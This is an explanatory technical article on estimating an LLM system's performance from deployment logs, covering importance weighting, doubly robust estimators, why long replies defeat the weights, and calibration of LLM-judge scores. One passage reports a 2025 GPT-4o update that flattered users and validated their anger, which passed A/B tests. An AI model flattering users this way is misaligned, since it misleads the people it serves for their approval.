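# Counterfactual Replay and Calibrated Reward Models for Evaluating LLM Systems Before Deployment

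## What a log records and what replay must estimate

Counterfactual replay uses the logs of a deployed system to estimate how a different version would have performed on the same traffic. News sites and recommendation services used such methods before products built on large language models (LLMs) became common. Teams running LLM systems now face the same question whenever they rewrite a prompt, swap a model or add a tool.

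Suppose a shop's support assistant has answered customers for a month under prompt A, the instruction the model receives before every conversation. The team has now written prompt B, which tells the assistant to look up the customer's order before mentioning delivery times. The team has logs only from A, but wants to know whether B is better before using it with customers.

### Policies

In the technical literature, A and B are *policies*. A policy is whatever turns a context into a response. For an LLM system, that means the whole configuration: the model, its prompt, retrieval, tools and sampling settings (which control how random the choice of each word is). The *logging policy* is the one that was live when the team made the records, and the *candidate policy* is the one whose performance the team wants to estimate. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and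 Provost, 2026) and much other work on the subject call the candidate the "target policy".

The policy includes the settings, code and system prompt around the model as well as the model itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints of worse answers from the company's coding assistant to three changes, none of them to the model's weights. Engineers had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. They had shipped a caching change with a bug that, once a session had been idle for over an hour, discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn. They had also added an instruction about length to the system prompt, which lowered the score by 3% on one of the evaluations that Anthropic ran afterwards. A log that identified the policy only by model name would not distinguish the sessions before each change from those after it.

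In practice, new versions also tend to change several things at once. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes four successive versions of a card-delivery support agent at the bank Nubank. The third combined a newer model with new prompt rules for routing and concise replies. The fourth changed the model again and added tools for changing the customer's address. Comparing two such versions gives only the combined effect of all the changes between them.

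### The log record

For replay, each record has to hold enough to reconstruct the moment at which the assistant replied. In the shop's case that would be roughly this:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Context | The customer's message, the conversation before it, and any help pages or account details, as the model received them |
| Response | The full text that the customer saw, with any tool calls |
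| Policy version | An identifier from which the team can recover the model, prompt, tools and settings |
| Propensity | The probability with which policy A produced this response, where the system can supply it |
| Tool results | What the order database returned at the time |
| Outcome | A request for a human agent, a survey score, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or the absence of any of these |

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes an older, simpler form of the record. The paper's Microsoft service picked one action from a menu, such as an article for a news page or a pointer to a likely fix in a tech-support chat. It stored the context, the action, the reward that followed and the probability of picking that action. When the menu is ten articles, the software already has that probability. For a paragraph of free text, the probability,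 or propensity, is the product of the probabilities of every word fragment in it. The team must either save this very small number at the time or reconstruct it later with some difficulty, and many LLM logs may lack it.

Most errors that spoil such a log are mundane. Agarwal and colleagues found systems that stored a reference to a database entry instead of its contents, and another process changed the entry before anyone read the record. On the MSN home page, editors sometimes locked a story in place, and a typical system would log the editors' choice with the probability of the algorithm's choice. The shop would make the same mistake if a safety filter replaced the assistant's draft with a stock apology and the log paired the apology with the draft's propensity. Closing some records earlier than others also overrepresents quick outcomes, because a customer who asks for a human does so within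 minutes, while one who got a wrong delivery date comes back two days later. The Microsoft service therefore waited a fixed period for every record and then entered a default value if no outcome had arrived.

Tool results need their own field because the model will call tools under prompt B that it did not call under prompt A. Suppose a customer asked on the 3rd where her parcel was, and the model under A gave the standard delivery times without checking. To replay that chat under B, the team needs the order's status on the 3rd. If the replay uses the live database, which now shows that the parcel arrived, B will appear better informed than it could have been on the 3rd.

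To check for this sort of error, *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (Schultzberg and Ottens, 2024), a paper from the music service Spotify, recommends rerunning the current production model on logged inputs and comparing the results with what users received. For a recommender, the two should match. An LLM that samples its words at random will rarely repeat itself exactly, so the shop would have to compare rates, such as how often the assistant transfers the customer or cites a date, rather than wording.

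The usable log also omits some traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company's replay work used only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used for model improvement, with identifying details removed first. The technical paper on the same project, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), adds that the team excluded enterprise traffic, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments. Their estimates are most reliable for the traffic that remained.

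### The value of a policy

What the team wants to know has a compact name. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, write it as

V(π′) = E[Y(π′)].

Here π′ ("pi prime") is the candidate policy, and Y(π′) is the outcome a conversation would have had if the candidate had served it. E is the average over all conversations in the traffic and over the randomness in what the model writes and how the customer reacts. V(π′) is the candidate's *value*. If the shop's outcome is "settled without a human agent", V(π′) is the share of last month's conversations that B would have settled without one.

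If every record has an outcome, the team can calculate A's value directly from the log. For example, if 7,000 of 10,000 conversations ended without a human agent, A's value is 70%. The team can't calculate B's value this way, even with another year of logs under A, because A answered every conversation and the log records only how customers reacted to its replies. Ordinary machine-learning tests don't have this limitation. A photograph labelled "dog", for example, can be used to score any image classifier, including ones built later.

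The formula requires two choices, and the first is which outcome to use as Y. Alcobaça and colleagues track a self-service rate, the share of sessions that customers complete without asking for a human, and a satisfaction score from a survey after the chat. When Nubank replaced the model behind its card-management agent, the self-service rate rose by 8.82 percentage points, but the survey score showed no statistically significant change. Whether the new policy had a higher value therefore depends on which of the two measures the bank had chosen as Y.

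The evaluator must also choose where in a conversation to start the replay. B's first reply would have led the customer to send a different second message, so "the same traffic" strictly means the same opening requests. If the replay starts partway through a conversation, the estimate applies only to B's next response, given A's earlier replies.

### Thumbs and self-selection

Averaging the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in the log does not reliably estimate even A's value, because few users click and those who do are not a random sample.

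Suppose 1,000 customers chat with the assistant and 800 leave satisfied. One in fifty of the satisfied customers clicks thumbs-up, and one in ten of the dissatisfied customers clicks thumbs-down. The log holds 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, which gives 44% approval for an assistant that satisfied 80% of its customers. The error also distorts comparisons between prompts. If prompt B satisfies 850 customers and clicking habits stay the same, its approval is 53%, so a five-point gain in satisfaction appears as a nine-point gain in approval. If B also ends each chat by asking whether the answer helped, more satisfied customers will click, and approval will rise without any change in quality.

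*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployment where raw feedback implied 34% quality and the corrected figure was 83%. Both figures come from an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote, and it would be unwise to rely on them. In the paper's own experiments, the raw average missed the truth by 25 to 43 percentage points, but Morandi and Viswanathan simulated the feedback, so those errors follow from the clicking habits they assumed.

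The best direct evidence comes from an older study of music ratings. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) asked users of a Yahoo internet radio service to rate ten randomly chosen songs, and compared these ratings with those the same people had chosen to give in ordinary use. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs. Part of that gap arose because listeners could steer the station towards music they liked. But about 65% of users also said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. Around 94% reported rating songs they love "very often", against 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs they feel neutral about. Self-selection raised the average rating here but probably lowers it in a support chat, so a team cannot reuse a correction from another product.

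### Last month against this month

Suppose the team instead ships B to everyone and compares this month's self-service rate with last month's. It now has real outcomes under both prompts, but they come from different months. Perhaps a courier strike ended, a sale began, or the shop redesigned its returns page. Any of these could change the rate by more than the new prompt does.

Williams and colleagues tracked rates of undesired behaviour in ChatGPT over several model releases. For the median category, the rate varied more within the life of one release than it changed from one release to the next, but the reverse was true for the categories that changed most. OpenAI also updated system prompts during those releases, so some of the drift within a release was a change of policy in the sense used here. Whatever its cause, such drift makes it hard to compare two months on a dashboard. Anthropic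 had the same difficulty in its Claude Code investigation. The three changes affected different slices of traffic on different dates, and at first the company could hardly distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

An *A/B test* removes the problem by running both policies at once. The team assigns each user at random to A or B and compares average outcomes, so strikes and sales affect both groups alike. Schultzberg and Ottens argue that such a live test is the only way to validate a recommender without strong assumptions, and the same seems true of measuring an LLM system's effects on users. But a test takes time and traffic, and it exposes customers to any faults in B. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing programme for a conversational assistant at Meta in which each readout takes seven days and a typical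 experiment settles only a handful of the candidates that teams want to compare.

Randomization also does not fix a badly chosen outcome. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), small A/B tests before launch had looked good because users seemed to like the model. The company had metrics for thumbs, preferences and usage, but none that measured sycophancy in enough detail.

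### Three routes from the log to an estimate

So the shop wants to estimate B's value before testing B. Landesberg and Narayan distinguish three ways to do this.

*Reweighting* keeps the old responses. In some of last month's chats, A looked up the order unprompted, as B would have done. The team averages the recorded outcomes using importance weights computed from the two policies' propensities, so those chats count more and chats where A recited a delivery time count less. These outcomes come from real customers, but if A never looked up an order, the log contains no such chats to weight more heavily.

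In *regeneration*, the team cuts each logged conversation just after a customer's message, leaving a *prefix*, and has B write the next reply in place of the logged one. Every new reply is B's, but no customer has read it, so it has no outcome and the team must estimate what the outcome would have been.

The *hybrid* route uses both. It scores B's new replies, then corrects the scorer's errors using the logged replies, which have a trusted outcome as well as a score. The correction gives more weight to logged replies that B was likely to write.

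Regeneration is attractive for LLMs because, as Landesberg and Narayan point out, generating text is much cheaper than grading it well. Classical off-policy evaluation, where these methods come from, assumes that nobody can run the candidate, but anybody can run an LLM. This contrast is not absolute, since Schultzberg and Ottens also describe running new ranking models over logged queries. They face much the same difficulty, because nobody has judged the results that users never saw. The shop can run B on 10,000 prefixes overnight, but an expert would need 500 hours to read the replies at three minutes each.

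Teams usually let a machine score most of the responses. A *reward model* is any automatic scorer of responses, such as a trained classifier, a model of human preferences, or an LLM instructed to act as a judge. A *reference label*, which some authors call an "oracle label", is the costly, trusted measurement that the score stands in for, such as an expert's rating or a user outcome. An expert can rate a reply that B generates during replay, but nobody can observe whether the customer would have come back after receiving it. When the reference label is a user outcome, the team therefore has to use chats that people actually had to learn how scores relate to outcomes.

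Li and colleagues train a classifier on logged conversations to predict whether the user will return for another session within six hours. They then replace each logged response with the candidate's, score it, and compare the candidate's average score with the current version's. They do not treat the raw score as a probability of return or as a forecast of the effect in an A/B test. Scores from LLM judges need the same caution, because these judges often give higher scores to longer and more elaborate answers, whether or not the answers are better. A team can calibrate the scores by fitting a map from score to expected reference label on a small sample that has both. The shop's sample would come from A's replies, though, and the judge may overrate B's replies because each includes an order number and a delivery date.

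## Estimates from logged responses alone

The simplest way to reuse a log is to keep only the records in which the new policy would have made the same choice as the old one. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) outlined this method. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) later tested it on Yahoo's front page, where each visitor saw one highlighted story from a pool of about 20.

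For a share of visitors, software picked the highlighted story at random. The researchers went through the records of these visits one by one and worked out which story a new selection rule would have picked for the same visitor. They kept the record if it was the story the visitor had seen and discarded it otherwise. The click rate among the kept records was their estimate for the new rule.

This is fair because the logged stories were picked at random. With K stories in the pool, each record has a one-in-K chance of being kept, whatever the visitor or story, so the kept records are a random sample of the visits that the new rule would have handled. However, most records are discarded. With 20 stories in the pool, about 2 million of about 40 million records would be kept. Li, Chu and colleagues prove that, for a rule that stays the same throughout, the likely error is proportional to the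 square root of K/L, where L is the number of records in the log. A pool of 80 stories would therefore need four times as many records as a pool of 20 for the same likely error.

### The Yahoo estimates against live traffic

The researchers compared their offline estimate with live results from the same ten days in November 2009, when a separate group of visitors received whichever story a production algorithm ranked highest at the time. The estimate of that policy's click rate came very close to the live rate on each day, once the researchers counted consecutive views of one story by one person as a single view. They made this adjustment because visitors in the live group kept seeing the same top-ranked story, and people are probably less likely to click on a story the fifth time they see it.

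A harder test used algorithms that learned from clicks as they ran. The simplest showed everyone the most popular story, another showed the most popular story among visitors of similar age and gender, and the most complex predicted clicks from each visitor's features. The offline and live click rates could not match exactly, because editors sometimes forced a story onto the live page and the log did not record this. Li, Chu and colleagues instead checked whether the ratio of offline to live click rate was the same for different algorithms on the same day. They plotted one algorithm's daily ratio against another's, so a slope of 1 would suggest that the editors' interventions distorted both equally.

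The slope was 1.019 for the two simpler algorithms over 16 days in 2009, and 1.113 for the simplest against the most elaborate over 18 days in 2010. The researchers took both results as evidence that offline comparisons preserve the live order, but the larger slope is weaker evidence for this. If the distortion differs between two algorithms by around a tenth, an offline comparison can get the order wrong whenever the true gap is smaller than that. In the paper's own offline runs, a personalized algorithm beat a similar non-personalized one by only 4.4%.

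For the shop, the same method would keep only the chats in which prompt B would have produced A's reply word for word. Those would mostly be stock greetings, if there were any. The shop also couldn't collect better data as Yahoo did, by sending customers randomly chosen replies.

### From matching to weighting

Suppose the shop had been more cautious and had let a router choose between the two prompts for a month. The router chose B with probability 0.2 for billing queries and 0.5 for technical ones. B handled 200 of the 1,000 billing queries and settled 120. It handled 500 of the 1,000 technical queries and settled 400.

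B settled 520 of its 700 chats, a raw success rate of 0.743. This rate is higher than B would achieve after a full release, because the router sent it a larger share of technical queries, which are easier for B. They made up 71% of its chats but are only half of all traffic. If B handled everything, it would settle about 60% of billing queries and 80% of technical ones, for an overall rate of 0.70.

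*Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) corrects the mix by giving each record a weight:

IPS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ, where wᵢ = π′(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / π₀(Aᵢ | Xᵢ).

Here Xᵢ is the context of record i, Aᵢ the logged action and Yᵢ the outcome. The top of the fraction is the candidate's probability of taking that action in that context, and the bottom is the logging policy's propensity. Since the candidate always uses B, a billing chat under B gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, a technical chat under B gets 1/0.5 = 2, and every chat under A gets 0. The estimate is (5 × 120 + 2 × 400) / 2,000 = 0.70.

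The reason this works is a cancellation. An action with a propensity of 0.2 appears in the log a fifth as often as it would if the policy always took it, and counting it five times makes up the difference. IPS is *unbiased*, meaning right on average over many possible logs, under these conditions:

- The logging policy sometimes takes every action that the candidate might take. This is the *overlap* condition. An assistant that always writes the likeliest next word violates it, because it gives one reply in each context a probability of 1 and all others 0.
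- The propensities are correct.
- The recorded context includes everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. If staff had moved angry customers to prompt A by hand, the weights would not correct for it.

IPS is also sensitive to luck. Suppose chance had given B 230 billing queries instead of 200, and B had settled the same 60% of them, or 138. IPS would now return 0.745, although B is no better than before. The *self-normalized* form (SNIPS) divides by the total weight instead of the number of records:

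SNIPS = Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

This gives 1,490 / 2,150 = 0.693, much closer to 0.70. SNIPS has a small bias in short logs because its denominator is also random, but under the same conditions the bias disappears as the log grows. Unlike IPS, SNIPS can't return a success rate above 100%. The Yahoo estimate is a special case of SNIPS in which every kept record has weight K, every discarded record has weight 0, and the K cancels.

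Unequal weights cost precision even when they are correct. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*,

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

In the original example, the weights add up to 2,000 and their squares to 7,000, so the 700 chats under B have an effective sample size of about 571. The shop could accept this modest loss.

### Adding a prediction of the outcome

The *direct method* (DM) uses no weights. The team trains a model on the log to predict the outcome of taking action a in context x, written m̂(x, a), and then averages the predictions for the actions that the candidate would take:

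DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π′(a | Xᵢ) m̂(Xᵢ, a).

The estimate is unbiased if the model's predictions are right on average over the candidate's actions. A model that learns B's success rate separately for billing and technical queries gives an estimate of 0.70. A model that ignores the query type predicts 0.743 for every chat, so its estimate has the same error as the raw rate.

The *doubly robust* estimator (DR) starts from these predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

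DR = DM + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)).

The term in brackets is the prediction error for record i. With the model that ignores query type, B's billing chats produced 28.6 fewer successes than predicted and its technical chats 28.6 more. Weighting the billing errors by 5 and the technical errors by 2 gives a correction of −0.043, which lowers the estimate from 0.743 to 0.70. The estimator is unbiased if either the propensities or the predictions are correct, as long as the team trains the predictor on records it doesn't use for the correction.

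The table shows what each method returns when the shop makes a mistake. The "wrong propensities" come from an analyst who knows only that B handled 35% of all chats and so enters 0.35 for every query.

| Method | No mistakes | Wrong propensities | Model ignores query type | Both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS and SNIPS | 0.70 | 0.743 | 0.70 | 0.743 |
| Direct method | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
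| Doubly robust | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.743 |

Both mistakes here occurred because neither the analyst nor the model accounted for the query type. Doubly robust estimation needs only one of its two components to be correct, but in practice this offers less protection when a single gap in the log can make both wrong.

### Why long replies defeat the weights

The router chose between two prompts, so its propensities were moderate probabilities such as 0.2. If the action is the reply itself, the weight is a ratio of two tiny probabilities, each the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens (word fragments). The weight is therefore the product of one ratio per token, and its logarithm is the sum of the ratios' logarithms.

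Suppose the two policies are so similar that the log-ratio of their probabilities at each token has a standard deviation of only 0.2. For most tokens, one policy's probability is then within about 20% of the other's. If the log-ratios are independent across tokens, their variances of 0.04 add, so the log-weight of a 200-token reply has a variance of 8. When the log-weight is normally distributed with variance s², the effective sample size is exp(−s²) times the number of records.

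| Reply length | Variance of the log-weight | Effective sample size of 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 1 | 3,679 |
| 50 tokens | 2 | 1,353 |
| 100 tokens | 4 | 183 |
| 200 tokens | 8 | 3 |

For replies of 200 tokens, about 23 of the 10,000 records would typically carry half of the total weight, and the shop would need some three million chats for an effective sample of 1,000. These figures assume that tokens deviate independently. If neighbouring tokens tend to deviate in the same direction, the effective sample is even smaller. Weighting whole conversations also shrinks it, because the product then includes the tokens of every reply. The problem is also worse for a model that reasons at length before it answers, because the shop must either include the hidden reasoning in the product or add up the probabilities of all the reasoning that could have led to the same reply, which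 nobody can do.

Landesberg and Narayan simulated this with exact weights to exclude errors in the propensities. As sequences grew from 25 to 400 tokens, the typical error of IPS under medium and large policy changes rose from about 0.02 to about 0.5 on their outcome scale. The error stayed much lower under the smallest change, so weighting text may still be usable for short replies from two nearly identical policies.

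With real models, the propensities are also uncertain. Landesberg and Narayan obtained them by *teacher forcing*, which means feeding a finished response back through a model and recording the probability it gives to each token. To test this method, they compared a Llama model with a clone that had the same prompt but a different random seed. All the weights should have been 1, giving an effective sample size of 100% of the records. The actual effective sample size was 26%, below their suggested minimum of 30%, which they attribute to rounding and inconsistencies in the service that ran the model. For the three candidates that were not clones, it was between 0.4% and 0.7%. They also report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer teacher forcing for chat models, so many teams could not compute these weights.

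To make the weights more even, Landesberg and Narayan replaced each raw weight with a smoother one that depends only on the score an LLM judge gave the response. The effective sample size jumped to more than 80%, but the resulting estimates ordered pairs of policies no better than chance. This can happen because effective sample size measures how even the weights are, not whether they are correct. For example, setting every weight to 1 would give an effective sample size of 100%, but the estimate for the candidate would just be the value of the logging policy.

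### The coverage-limited bound

Landesberg and Narayan offer a different explanation, based on how often the logging policy writes the kind of response that the candidate would write. They mark out a region of responses typical of the candidate and prove that the standard error (SE) of an IPS estimate obeys

SE ≥ (σ/√n) × (α/√β) × √(1 + χ²).

In this bound, α is the share of the candidate's responses that fall in the region, and β, called coverage, is the share of the logged responses that do. The number of records is n, and σ is the least noise that remains in the outcome once the prompt and response are fixed. χ² measures how differently the two policies spread their responses within the region.

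The variance of a weighted outcome is at least the noise variance σ² times the average squared weight. The region contributes exactly (α²/β)(1 + χ²) to that average, and everything outside it can only add more, so the variance is at least σ²(α²/β)(1 + χ²). Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the bound.

Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure of IPS to low coverage, but their own figures suggest that coverage explains little of it. One candidate, "premium", replaced the logging policy's 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a 405-billion-parameter one. Its coverage was 19.0%, and they report that its standard error was at least 23.8 times what it would otherwise have been. They define the region so that α is 0.9, which makes the coverage factor 0.9/√0.19, or about 2.1. They don't explain how they arrived at 23.8, but if it is the product of the two factors in the bound, the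 mismatch term must account for the remaining factor of about 11.5. Coverage would have to be about 0.14% to increase the standard error 24-fold on its own.

Another candidate, which kept the 70-billion-parameter model and changed only the system prompt, supports the same conclusion. Its coverage was much higher, at 49.4%, but its penalty was also much larger, at 60.5. Coverage accounts for a factor of only 1.3, which leaves a factor of about 47 for the mismatch.

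A response belongs to the region if its average surprisal per token under the candidate model is no higher than that of 90% of the candidate's own responses. Many fluent replies meet this condition, including many that the candidate would almost never generate in full. The weights inside the region can therefore still differ enormously. The mismatch term captures these differences, so it largely restates the old problem of unequal weights.

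The penalties also seem inconsistent with the effective sample sizes. If the weights average 1, as they should, the penalty can't exceed one over the square root of the effective share of the records. For "premium", whose effective share is 0.7%, that limit is about 12, half the published figure. With weights this uneven, a sample of 5,000 can easily miss the largest ones and distort both the penalty and the effective sample size, so neither can be trusted much beyond its order of magnitude.

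The bound also doesn't explain why the smoothed weights failed. Its proof uses the exact ratio of the two propensities. An estimator with smoothed weights can have a smaller standard error than the bound allows, but the smoothing introduces bias. The paper's advice to avoid logs-only estimates when coverage is below 70% still seems sensible for free text. But the coverage factor at 70% is only 1.08, so passing that threshold wouldn't guarantee that the weights are usable.

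### Fewer and coarser actions

If a policy also makes a few discrete choices, such as whether to call a tool, the most direct remedy is to treat those choices as the action instead of the whole text. The team can then evaluate the choices while leaving the text generator unchanged, and the weights will be similar to those in the router example.

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, tried this with a coach that answered questions about users' wearable data. They described each turn by the tool the coach used (none, web search, code or email) and by whether the reply was concise or detailed, giving eight possible actions. Each turn's weight was the ratio for the tool choice times the ratio for the style. They could then estimate how the coach would have done if it had always used a tool or never used one.

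The pilot had seven users, all students, who produced 350 turns over 23 sessions and rated 280 of them. The coach had not logged its propensities, so Ozolcer and Bae trained classifiers to estimate them from the conversation and the user's characteristics. Their diagnostics are mixed:

- They capped weights at 50, and the cap affected at most 0.29% of the weights, or about one turn. The explosion that ruins weights on free text did not happen.
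- The estimated probabilities were off by about 5 percentage points on average for style but 16 points for tools. An error of that size matters. If the true propensity is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.36, the weight falls from 5 to 2.8.
- Users left a fifth of the turns unrated, and not at random. The doubly robust estimate of satisfaction therefore also divides by each turn's estimated probability of getting a rating.

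Always using a tool had the highest value on the researchers' combined score, at 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524). Never using one scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). The intervals overlap, and the order depends on how the researchers weighted the parts of the score. Never using a tool did better on their unweighted measure of tool success and engagement, at 0.328 against 0.229, and estimated satisfaction was nearly the same for both policies.

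Ozolcer and Bae also report that constant tool use would harm people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The pilot had only seven users across four such groups, fewer than two per group on average, so this result could easily reflect one person's tastes. They describe the findings as early and the sample as too small for firm statistical conclusions. They evaluate each turn separately and do not claim to estimate how a whole conversation would have changed. They did not try the preferred policy on live users, so nobody knows whether the estimates were right. The pilot is best read as a demonstration that the method runs on real LLM logs.

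The shop could use this method to evaluate order lookups if the system, under prompt A, made them in some chats but not in other similar ones. It could not learn what happens when prompt B also changes the wording of the reply, because the method assumes that the text after each choice stays the same.

### Weighting by similarity

Another group of methods still uses the text of the replies but doesn't require them to be identical. Two replies that say "your parcel arrives on Tuesday" in different words should please a customer about equally, so a record of one is evidence about the other. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two sentences are. It replaces the probability that a policy writes the exact logged sentence with the probability that it writes something similar. Two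 policies are far more likely to write similar sentences than identical ones, so the weights vary less.

The method is biased whenever similar sentences have different outcomes. "Your parcel arrives on the 3rd" and "your parcel arrives on the 13th" are close by most measures of similarity, but one of them may lead the customer to return angry. A wider neighbourhood stabilises the weights further but includes more such pairs. Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues developed the method to learn from users' clicks which prompts produce appealing film descriptions, a somewhat different task from forecasting the value of one finished candidate.

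*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) does not use propensities. It starts with old responses that have human labels and a larger set of new, unlabelled responses from the candidate. An embedding model turns each prompt and response into a point, with similar texts close together. The method then weights the old points so that they resemble the new ones as closely as possible. It measures resemblance by *optimal transport*, the least total distance that weight must be moved to turn one set of points into the other.

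In the basic version the solution is simpler than the name suggests. Because the weights are free to take any value, the cheapest plan sends each new response to its nearest old one. The weight of an old response is then just the share of new responses that lie closest to it. The estimate has the same structure as the doubly robust one:

OTROPE = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(new response j) + Σᵢ wᵢ (human label i − ĝ(old response i)).

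Here ĝ is an automatic score, for instance from an LLM judge, and N is the number of new responses. In effect, the estimate corrects the score of each new response by the judge's error on the most similar old response. Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the data grow if either the reweighted old responses come to match the new ones or the automatic score becomes accurate.

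An artificial example with 1,000 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled points, repeated 200 times, illustrates the advantage. When the two policies were far apart, the ordinary weights were nearly all close to zero, so the correction in the doubly robust estimator almost vanished and the errors of the automatic score remained. OTROPE had the lowest average error of the methods compared. The example deliberately used a flawed scorer and a severe shift, so it shows that the method can help under such conditions but not how often they occur.

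OTROPE suits models whose interface doesn't expose probabilities. It requires the candidate to write new responses first, so it isn't strictly a logs-only method. The nearest old response may also be very different from the new one. If A never quoted an order number, the judge's error on every B reply that quotes one will be estimated from a reply that doesn't.

### Rankings and predictions without a run

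Some logs record people's preferences among several responses rather than the outcome of a single response. Bhargava and colleagues adapted off-policy evaluation to such feedback in 2024. Xiang and colleagues point out that this work focuses on evaluating rankings of responses rather than the quality of what a model generates. It would help a team choose how to rank draft replies, but it doesn't directly estimate the share of customers whose problem a new prompt would solve.

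Prompt-OIRL (Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) relies on prediction alone to choose prompts for arithmetic problems. It uses records of which prompts led a language model to the right answer on which problems to train a reward model that predicts success from the problem and the prompt. It can then pick a promising prompt for a new problem without running the language model on any of the options. This is the direct method with the prompt as the action, and it has the same weakness. If a prompt is unlike those in the records, the prediction is an extrapolation, and the log contains no data to correct it.

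Prompt-OIRL saved the cost of calling a language model, which mattered more in 2023. With regeneration, a reward model can score the candidate's actual reply, which gives it much more information than the prompt alone.

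## Calibrating a reward model against trusted labels

Once the system has generated replies to last month's prefixes using prompt B, an LLM judge can score all 10,000 overnight. Even if the scores run from 0 to 1, their average usually isn't a success rate, for reasons that depend on the kind of reward model.

### Why a raw score is not an outcome

Many reward models learn from pairs of replies to the same prompt, where a person preferred one of the two. The standard training method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each reply a score r and predicts that a person will prefer reply 1 to reply 2 with probability

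1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores. Adding 5 to every score on one prompt and 50 to every score on another changes none of them, because each comparison is between replies to the same prompt. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a helpfulness model this way at Meta. The shop could use such a model to compare B's reply with A's on the same prompt, but it couldn't turn an average score of 3.1 into a share of satisfied customers.

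An LLM judge with a written rubric scores on a fixed scale, but length and many other features can bias its scores. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports testing judges for 12 such biases. Of these, length had the largest effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo. That model is old, but stronger ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also highly susceptible to several of the biases.

A classifier that predicts user reactions outputs a probability, but that probability applies to the training data, where the reaction may be far more common than in live traffic. For example, users of Meta's assistant gave a "Love" reaction to about 0.1% of its messages. Han and colleagues oversampled those messages until they made up 10% of a million training examples.

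The correction is easiest in odds, p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a reply gets the reaction are the base odds multiplied by a factor for the evidence in the reply itself. Oversampling changes the base odds and leaves the evidence alone, so

true odds = score odds × (true base odds / training base odds).

In training, the base odds were 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1, so the evidence must have multiplied the base odds by 9. In live traffic, the base odds are 0.001/0.999, or 1/999. Multiplying these odds by 9 gives about 0.009, a probability of about 0.9%.

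The team should correct the scores before averaging them. Suppose every reply from candidate C scores 0.5, while half of candidate D's replies score 0.1 and half score 0.8. C has the higher raw average, 0.50 against 0.45. After correction, a score of 0.1 corresponds to 0.1%, 0.5 to 0.9%, and 0.8 to 3.5%, so the expected rate is 0.9% for C and 1.8% for D. The formula assumes that the classifier was accurate on its training mix and that the oversampling was random among the messages with a reaction.

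### Isotonic calibration by hand

Nobody has a complete list of such distortions, so repairing them one at a time is a poor strategy. Calibration instead fits the whole map from score to reference label at once. Landesberg and Narayan fit this map by *isotonic regression*, which assumes only that the expected label never falls as the score rises.

Suppose experts rate 100 of A's replies from 0 to 1, and the judge has given 25 of them each of four scores.

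| Judge's score | Mean label | Calibrated value | Share of B's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 40% |

The team works up from the lowest score. The mean label rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and then falls to 0.40, which breaks the rule. The team pools the replies that scored 0.4 and 0.6 and assigns each of them the joint mean, 0.45. If the groups differed in size, the larger one would count for more. The values 0.30, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.70 never fall, so the fit is finished. No other map that obeys the rule has a smaller squared error on these labels.

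B's raw average is 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.60. With the calibrated values, it is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.535. A's replies are spread evenly over the four scores, so its raw average is 0.50 and its calibrated average is 0.475. B therefore leads by 0.10 on the judge's raw scores but by only 0.06 after calibration.

Pooling never changes the overall mean, so A's calibrated average exactly equals the average of its labels. The map is flat beyond the scores in the sample. If the judge gives some of B's replies 0.95, the map still assigns them 0.70, and the labels can't show whether that is too low or too high. Landesberg and Narayan treat it as a warning sign if more than 5% of a candidate's scores fall outside the labelled range.

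### Taking length into account

A map based on the score alone gives every reply that scored 0.8 the same value. Suppose half of A's replies at that score were short, with a mean label of 0.80, and half were long, with a mean label of 0.60. If nine in ten of B's replies at that score are long, their expected label is 0.62, but the map still gives them 0.70, the mean label for A's replies at that score.

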